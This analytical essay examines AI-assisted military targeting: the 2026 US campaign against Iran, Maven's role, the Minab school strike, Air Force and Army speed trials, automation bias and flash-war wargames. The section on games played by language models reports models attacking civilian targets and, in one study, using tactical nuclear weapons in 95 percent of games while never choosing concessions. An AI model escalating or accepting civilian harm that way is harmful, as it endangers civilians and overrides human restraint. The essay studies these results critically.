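The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The pace was highest early on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 5,500 targets struck by March 11, or about 460 a day, which implies fewer than 300 a day afterwards.

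Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, had been part of Maven since late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by importance. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. These accounts are easier to reconcile if many of the thousand targets were already in military databases, because ranking known sites is a much smaller task than discovering new ones. It isn't publicly known how many targets the software found that people had not already listed.

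American officials praised the time saved. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems, so an officer could identify a target, choose a plan and act on it in one place. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also said humans would "always make final decisions".

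Cooper's two statements are compatible because, as with Delta in Ukraine, much of the time saved came from connecting systems and preparing plans. Neither official said how long an officer spent on each approval. We can't work it out from the average of 340 strikes a day, or one every four minutes, because many officers can work at once. If each officer spent eight hours a day on reviews, 50 officers could give every target about 70 minutes, and five could give it about seven.

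Critics doubt that a promise of human approval means much without such details. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just accept what the machine recommends. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing's official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor opportunity to learn how officers had reviewed targets in Iran.

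### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were sending the children home. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites research by Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the death toll between 157 and 168.

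The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Journalists have pieced together how it became a target, largely from anonymous officials:

1. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians separated the building from the base. They put up a fence, opened public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt, according to Just Security.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database.
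3. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to set coordinates, without checking them against current images.
4. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed warnings that intelligence on Iran was out of date and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
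5. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes sources who said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

The Pentagon has not published official findings. NPR (2026) and others reported that a preliminary military assessment in March found the United States at fault. An outside general then led a formal investigation and submitted the results to Central Command in April, but Central Command was still holding them in July. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the attack, and in July that a mistake was possible. According to the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth told reporters on October 20 that the investigation was continuing and the results would come out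 when the time was right.

### What part AI played at Minab

There is little evidence that AI picked the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who collect intelligence and build target lists. They say the compound would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance, and that it probably came from a list Central Command had compiled over decades. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

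Klare, however, writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true if Maven built its list from the old database. In that case, people made the original mistake and the software passed it on.

The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) relayed American media reports from September that Pentagon investigators had named over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence and old images. Some staff at Central Command had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If this report is right, staff were relying on a check that the software did not perform.

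That is a serious failure, close to automation bias, but it is different from software choosing a school as a target. This account is also hard to reconcile with the earlier reports that commanders received warnings and bypassed them. The two accounts may concern different people, or different systems that did not share alerts.

AI might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that software can compare old and new satellite images, and that an internet search could have found the school. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have requested an image comparison, but it's unclear whether anyone did. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified only about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, though, and an internet search doesn't depend on it.

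Cuts to the staff who protect civilians may have mattered more than any software. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under Hegseth had stopped the office's work on updating the lists of sites the military must not strike. People there already knew the lists were out of date.

### Fixed and fleeting targets

The base at Minab had been there for more than a decade, and the United States chose the day the war began, so nothing about the building forced anyone to hurry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. How much checking is feasible depends partly on the time available, and the United States had years to check this target.

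A fixed target can still be urgent on the first day, because attackers want to destroy radars before their bombers arrive and ships before they leave port. Even if the strike must happen at a particular hour, staff can check the target against a recent picture the week before. Spending five minutes on each of the 13,000 targets would have taken about 1,080 hours, or one week's work for 27 people. New satellite images might have taken longer to obtain, but commanders could also have postponed the strikes whose intelligence was oldest.

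For fixed targets, then, the software's main contribution was volume, which can be a military advantage. American officials argued that striking quickly and without pause prevented Iran from rebuilding its forces. If a country can repair or replace 100 sites a day, an attacker needs to strike more than that to make progress, so 340 strikes a day would soon succeed where 50 never would. But the argument depends on the extra targets being worth hitting, and officers who have run out of important sites may only be working faster through a list of minor ones.

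Mobile missile launchers are different because they can leave before an attack arrives. Suppose a launcher fires, which reveals its position, and drives away ten minutes later. An aircraft 60 km away, flying at 250 metres per second, needs four minutes to reach it. That leaves six minutes to locate the launcher, identify it, choose the aircraft and approve the attack. If staff take 20 minutes to pass the sighting between several headquarters, they will miss the launcher. If software does the same work in three minutes, an officer has three minutes to decide, so faster software makes timely human approval possible.

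Launchers are also easy to mistake for other things. During the 1991 war with Iraq, American aircraft spent weeks hunting mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any launchers rather than decoys or ordinary trucks. Speed would have helped the aircrews, but so would a better way to distinguish launchers from vehicles such as fuel tankers.

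Albergotti writes that the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, where saving time is most useful. The White House's categories don't show how many of the targets in Iran were unknown or moving. Factories and most headquarters can't move, but some air defences can.

### The triage trap

Supporters think these systems can improve human judgment as well as speed. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that software can handle technical details and leave people more time for questions such as whether a strike is legal. She also thinks that having a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. Her example is the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft more safely. Automation works there because everyone agrees on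 what a good launch is and engineers can test for it. Whether a building is a legitimate target is harder to test, and the answer may change, for example if a school moves in.

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a process in which software decides which options reach the commander for approval. He distinguishes this from automation bias, which a commander shows by, for example, seeing three possible targets and wrongly picking the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software presents only one target, and the commander can approve or reject it without knowing that there were others. Training people to be more sceptical of the recommendation wouldn't show them the missing options.

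Staff officers have always filtered information for their commanders, so the trap is not entirely new. Talbert admits this, and puts more blame on institutions that reward speed than on the software. The scale may be new, because a single ranking rule can hide the same kind of option in thousands of cases, while different human analysts would probably make different mistakes. A commander can also ask an analyst what else they considered, but can learn this from software only if its designers kept a record.

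Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that the option of not striking can also disappear. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still anger an ally or turn a local community against the army. A system that ranks targets by military importance has no obvious place for such considerations, and a staff that approves hundreds of strikes a day will have little time to add them.

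Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people in missile defence. For deliberate strikes, he proposes some delays:

- a different person should authorise the attack from the one who found the target;
- the software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has made a first judgment;
- the officer who approves the strike should state in one sentence why the target qualifies;
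- rejecting a recommendation should take no more clicks than accepting it.

These ideas would take little time, but most of them probably would not have saved the school in Minab. An officer could have written in good faith that the building belonged to a naval base, because the database listed it as part of one. The information that it was a school had been lost before the reviewers saw the target. This resembles Talbert's trap, except that disconnected databases hid the information rather than an AI ranking.

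Talbert's more basic demand, that systems must show uncertainty and competing explanations, comes closer to addressing the problem. At Minab, though, the target-development platform reportedly displayed a warning that the intelligence was old, and commanders could still proceed. For a fixed target such as a building, the software could block the target from going forward until someone has looked at a recent image.

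## Trials of faster staffs, pilots and operators

Reports from a war rarely show how much software contributed, because the targets, the weapons and the number of staff change at the same time. In a trial, the same people can do similar work with and without the software. The US military has run many such trials since 2020, but its published results mostly cover how quickly the software makes a recommendation and rarely cover how long a person needs to check it.

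### The DASH experiments

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants are air battle managers, who follow a fight on screens and direct aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has split the work of command into 52 choices. Each of the first three sprints dealt with one.

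*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools. They then faced a similar battle with software that companies and Air Force programmers had written during the two-week event. This is a much better comparison than an officer's memory of how slow the work used to be, but the assisted run came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

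| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Not given | Average decision seven times as fast | Errors similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | 3 plans in about 16 min | 10 plans in about 8 s | Officially similar to people's, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Write a full plan | About 19 min | Under 1 min | 48% of people's plans viable, 97% for the best program |
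| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks together | 1 job in 50–60 min | 5 or 6 jobs in the same time | Not given |

The second trial made planning 16, 120 or 400 times as fast, depending on the calculation. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times as fast. The times in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude, fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, making planning 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also accounted for the larger number of plans and gave a figure of 400.

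According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two of the programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes to read the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem. The software ranked its solutions, so in practice an officer would look at the first few and never see the rest, which is the triage trap that Talbert describes.

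Claude admitted that some of the plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and an officer in a hurry could easily miss one. Ohlund said that one company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and he projected that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports that the trial exposed the software's limits.

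The third trial produced the most impressive result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that only 48 percent of the plans people wrote were viable, against 97 percent for the best program, but this compares the best of several programs with typical human performance. Breaking Defense reports more cautiously that "at least one" program made fewer errors than people did. The reported times are also slightly inconsistent. Ohlund said the software was up to 90 percent faster, which would cut 19 minutes to almost two, but he also said it took less than one minute.

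Surprisingly, the professionals wrote unworkable plans more than half the time. One explanation is that much of the work was unfamiliar, since the problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. A battle manager in the second trial told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. The software may therefore have helped partly because it covered a wider range of equipment than any one officer knew well. Adding a naval officer and a space specialist to the team might provide some of the same advantage.

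Checking takes up part of the time the software saves. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part in DASH 3, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. If an officer spent five minutes checking and correcting a plan that took the software one minute, the job would take six minutes instead of 19, making it about three times as fast.

The May 2026 trial, called MASH, combined the tools from the first three sprints. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team could complete five or six jobs in the time that one had taken a week earlier. This is probably the most realistic speed figure from the series, because it covers the team's whole job. But it is one officer's estimate, and his team had had another week of practice. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in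 MASH ABMS Test*, Host (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still "ongoing" in July.

All of these battles were simulated. In the third trial the organisers added weather by hand, for example by telling the teams that an airfield had closed. In MASH the programs exchanged data through software that the Air Force had built for the purpose, which is much easier than keeping them connected while an enemy jams the network. The scenarios included rules of engagement, but the official accounts don't mention the legal review that can slow real targeting.

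The next trial, in July 2026, was somewhat more demanding. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, but gives no figure for the time saved. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. According to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the trial still used an unclassified environment, though the Air Force designed the system so it could later move to classified networks.

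### Project Convergence

The US Army's best-known claim is that it cut the time from sensor to weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. It comes from Project Convergence, a series of experiments that began in the Arizona desert in 2020. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one of the engagements:

1. Satellites photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State.
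2. A program called Prometheus combined the data and identified a target.
3. The target appeared on a digital map.
4. A second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon.
5. Operators approved the recommendation.
6. A cannon fired at the target, 40 km away.

The 20 seconds run from data collection to the order to fire and don't include the shell's flight. Army officials said the time depended on network quality and the number of relays. A shell needs about 90 seconds to travel 40 km, calculated without air resistance.

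The baseline also differed between accounts. In the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, General John Murray compared the new system with the "10s of minutes" it took to put rounds on a target in earlier wars. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, he was already claiming "less than 20 seconds" before the final demonstration. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, Lieutenant General James Richardson said that soldiers at the National Training Center took an average of 14 minutes from seeing a target to hitting it, and that the 2021 experiment had cut this to "seconds".

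Under Richardson's definition, the 40-km shot would take 110 seconds, with 20 for the order and 90 for the flight. That is between seven and eight times as fast as 14 minutes, whereas going from 20 minutes to 20 seconds would be 60 times as fast. The smaller improvement would still matter a great deal against a vehicle about to drive away.

The conditions also differed. Soldiers at the National Training Center face an opposing force, while the Army had spent weeks preparing the demonstration in Arizona. Even so, a Janes reporter saw "multiple misfires". Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm what it had found. Unless the drone was already nearby, that check alone would have taken more than 20 seconds.

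A person approved every shot, so the Army's headline figure is evidence that human approval can fit into a very fast kill chain. But this was on a test range, where the approver didn't have to consider whether the target building was now being used as a school.

Richardson's biggest lesson from 2020 was that the network mattered most and that many of the Army's technologies could not exchange data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* lists operating under jamming as a draft aim for 2021. Defense Daily's *Army Details Project Convergence Data Informing Progress* reports that the Army tested its equipment in simulated degraded conditions that year.

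### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years trying out Maven before the United States used it against Iran. Citing a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. They add that it did this with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff.

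These statements are hard to reconcile. If 20 people performed about as well as the earlier cell, they were not 100 times as fast. The factor of 100 may originally have described the number of staff, since 2,000 is 100 times 20, or it may compare their speed with that of some other, slower process.

The saving in staff would be valuable even if each target took as long as before, because an army with few trained analysts could cover many more targets or assign several people to check each one. But the comparison is between peacetime work and the work of the 2003 staff, who were at war and had to deal with real aircraft, real mistakes and an enemy trying to hide.

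### Language models in staff planning

Language models could speed up the planning that a headquarters does before an operation. COA-GPT, an experimental system from researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, takes a written description of a mission and proposes courses of action within seconds. A commander can then ask it to revise them. The researchers tested it in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A game is a convenient test because it can score thousands of battles, but it also supplies tidy information about where the units are.

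In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, uses COA-GPT as his main example of what could go wrong. He wants armies to use such systems but worries that they will favour whatever is easy to count. As a warning, he cites the Vietnam War, in which the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count, and it was a poor guide to whether the enemy would give up. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders considered it an effective measure.

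This criticism applies to trials as well as software. The published DASH 3 scores measured whether a plan was viable and tactically valid. A plan can pass that test and still lose to an enemy who anticipates it. If commanders everywhere used similar software, their plans might also become easier to predict.

Officials who work with these systems make more modest claims than the headlines. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November 2026 conference at which the Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik said that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated analysis of intelligence "doesn't exist today" because analysis is partly an art. Language models are improving quickly, so this may not stay true for long, but it is useful evidence of what the Army was getting from them at the end of 2026.

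### Dogfights

Close-range air combat is the type of fighting most likely to happen at machine speed, because both aircraft manoeuvre constantly and a pilot who reacts late may not get another chance.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a competition between programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to nil. The program received its opponent's exact position throughout, which no real sensor can provide. The aircraft had only guns, so fights took place at very short range. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which American pilots are not allowed to practise because of the risk of collision. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel his aircraft move.

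The result was impressive, but it mostly showed that a program with perfect information can aim and manoeuvre better than a person. It couldn't show whether the program would have found the other aircraft or recognised it as an enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second, and a pilot with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would have used about a quarter of that time before responding. DARPA reported that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that software can fly this kind of combat safely, but they are weaker evidence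 that it can beat human pilots, because DARPA did not reveal who won.

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an AI program made by the German company Helsing, in a Gripen E fighter during practice fights beyond visual range. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

Reaction time matters much less at such distances. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes a minute to travel 60 km. Software might still choose better manoeuvres than a pilot, because it can compare many possibilities at once, but the pilot has time to decide whether to shoot. Even in a dogfight, a person could identify the opponent and authorise the attack before the aircraft come close, then let the software fly and aim.

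### Following the machine's advice

Faster advice is useful only if people can tell when to ignore it. They can err by accepting a machine's bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting its good advice (algorithm aversion).

Kahn and colleagues tested both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hard to see and the time limit was ten or seven seconds.

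In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and performance in the practice rounds. Practice performance matters because people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice, and the public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, close to chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets.

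The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of cases. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and received correct advice had no reason to change their answer, but would have counted as rejecting the advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about four ninths of rounds had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 520 easier rounds with AI advice if none were excluded. The study counts 516.

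Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their real-world example of algorithm aversion is also doubtful. They write that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner, but Aegis could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the claims about testing are honest. In the experiment those claims were meaningless because the advice was right or wrong at random, so exaggerated claims from a seller might sway the cadets too.

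Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years later than the public, when AI was much more familiar. They also faced no danger and finished in about 12 minutes. An officer who has been approving targets for ten hours might behave differently.

### More time to think, or less checking

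Some officials agree with Kahn that software can leave people more time for difficult questions. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, told the November conference that AI was most useful for taking people off low-value work so they could concentrate on tasks that need a person. Elizabeth Frost, who helped lead the July 2026 DASH trial, said it showed that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources".

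Both could be right, but a commander can use the saved minutes to handle more targets instead of thinking longer about each one. Sochia's team went from one job an hour to five or six. Had it kept to one, it would have had most of the hour left to look for mistakes. The Department of War presents the larger output as a benefit, because commanders could then carry out several kill chains at once.

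A trial could test this directly by inserting bad recommendations into the software's output and counting how many the operators catch under different time limits. The West Point experiment included bad advice, but it can't isolate the effect of time pressure because its rounds varied in difficulty as well as time. The researchers also measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, because participants in the harder ones couldn't always see enough to check the answer.

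Better software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. But less careful checking doesn't always mean worse results. Suppose a program writes 100 plans, 30 of them bad, and officers catch 80 percent of the bad ones, so six get through. If an improved program writes only three bad plans per 100 and the officers, who now trust it, catch just 20 percent of them, two or three get through. Fewer bad plans then reach the battlefield, unless commanders use the time saved to approve several times as many plans.

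## What wargames show about speed and escalation

One fear about automation is a "flash war", in which two sides' machines react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. The trials of staffs and pilots mostly measured how one side's people worked with software, and nobody has recorded a flash war, so the evidence comes from analogies and wargames. In a wargame, players make decisions in an invented conflict, and rules or umpires determine the results.

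### The flash-war hypothesis

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give one of the main scholarly statements of the idea. Their example involves swarms of armed drones, and runs roughly like this:

1. During a crisis, two countries deploy their swarms close together.
2. Each fears losing its swarm to a first strike, so it programs the drones to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second.
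3. One swarm's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or the other swarm makes a sudden move.
4. The first swarm counter-attacks, and the second responds.
5. The crisis becomes a war that neither government chose.

Altmann and Sauer argue that armed forces could not test encounters between opposing autonomous weapons in advance or foresee all the outcomes. They don't expect the same escalation when only one side has these weapons.

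The other well-known statement is Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on the same research, he examines two features of autonomous weapons: they may act faster, and people may have less control over what they do. The two often go together, but a weapon of any speed can have strict limits or almost none.

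In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes how the speed of war could raise nuclear risks before any machine fires. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly may fear that they won't have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. He notes that leaders' perception of speed matters more here than the actual speed, so exaggerated claims about it could themselves be dangerous. He also gives the counter-argument that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and decisions under time pressure.

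The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) adds that a war fought faster than people can follow might also be harder to end.

### The comparison with stock trading

Altmann and Sauer use the New York "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, to show that runaway interactions between programs really happen. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the crash, in which stock indices and the shares of important companies collapsed. Automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading and stopped the slide. Altmann and Sauer also mention a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million within weeks in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other.

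The Amazon textbook example shows the separate effects of speed and feedback. Suppose one program always charges 1 percent less than its rival, while the other charges 25 percent more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $100 book reaches $23.7 million after about 58 rounds. That takes about two months if the programs update daily and about one minute if they update every second. The price keeps rising at either speed because of the pricing rules, but faster updates leave people less time to stop it, and the Amazon sellers had weeks.

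Two armies' programs could have the same problem if each answered any attack with a slightly larger one. But a trade takes effect as soon as a computer matches the buyer and seller, while a missile takes time to reach its target. If two ships are 100 km apart and their missiles travel at 300 metres per second, each missile takes 333 seconds to arrive. If each ship waits to be hit before it responds, and its captain takes 60 seconds to decide, 393 seconds pass between one hit and the next. Software that decides in one second would reduce that to 334 seconds, a saving of only 15 percent.

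A missile's flight time gives much less protection if each ship responds to the other's launch instead. Both could then fire many missiles before the first one landed, and might be unable to recall any. After that the pace would drop, because ships have to reload and fleets have to move. A battle at that speed is therefore much easier to imagine than a whole war.

The comparison with finance understates the danger in another respect. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can halt every state's weapons. A government that pauses only its own weapons may lose them. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information, which might help them recognise an accident, but the agreement could not switch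 off the weapons.

Cyberattacks and jamming have no flight time, so they are better candidates for a flash exchange. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines in cyber and electronic warfare.

A fast exchange of this kind could also start a slower war. An automated cyberattack might spread by mistake into nuclear warning computers, and the other side might take this as preparation for a first strike. The risk is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a complication Horowitz also raises. But once the computers had failed, people would probably have minutes or hours to investigate, as they did in several real nuclear alarms. Their main difficulty might be finding out what the software had done.

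### Games with human players

The best-known game on this subject is one that RAND published in 2020 in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. People played China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future East Asia full of autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves, which doesn't give the number of players:

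1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
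4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the incidents in the Sasakawa account of the game mostly involve misunderstanding, with little evidence that speed mattered. The automated missile defences, probably the fastest systems involved, provoked no response. The blockade confused the Americans because they didn't understand its purpose, and the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed less serious because nobody was aboard. Blockades and submarine hunts also take hours or days. The game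 may have included faster incidents that the account leaves out.

RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when those roles were reversed. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement, and China to the second. But China was also the side trying to change the situation by force. RAND would have had to replay the game with the arrangements swapped to find out which difference mattered.

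*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared people and AI more directly. In its wargame, a human-led and an AI-led version of the US National Security Council each dealt with a crisis over Taiwan. The Americans playing China acted more aggressively against the AI-led council, apparently because it seemed to want to avoid confrontation. The human-led council decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. An AI that seems cautious could therefore make a crisis worse by encouraging the opponent. The councils' choices could explain this result even if both had decided slowly.

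Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing the equipment itself in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, as well as vehicles that used AI to understand their surroundings. This required changing the game's rules and its engagement statistics, which determine how well the vehicles fight. They then played out battles between company-sized forces. If the rules let an autonomous vehicle shoot first, we can learn from its victories how useful shooting first is in the game, but not whether a real vehicle would manage it.

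### Games played by language models

Games with experts are expensive, so researchers have increasingly used language models as players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, mentions two influential studies from 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and others found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The other compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the study also found considerable agreement between the two groups.

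Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, also began experimenting with wargames played by AI models in 2024, according to *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025). Futurism quotes her conclusion: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

Later studies used longer games. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations set in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. Every model sometimes attacked civilian targets, averaging from 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for LLaMA. A score for how much civilian harm the models would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, even though nobody made them decide faster.

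Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

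The scoring may have encouraged this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Real leaders can't count on gaining territory whenever they escalate.

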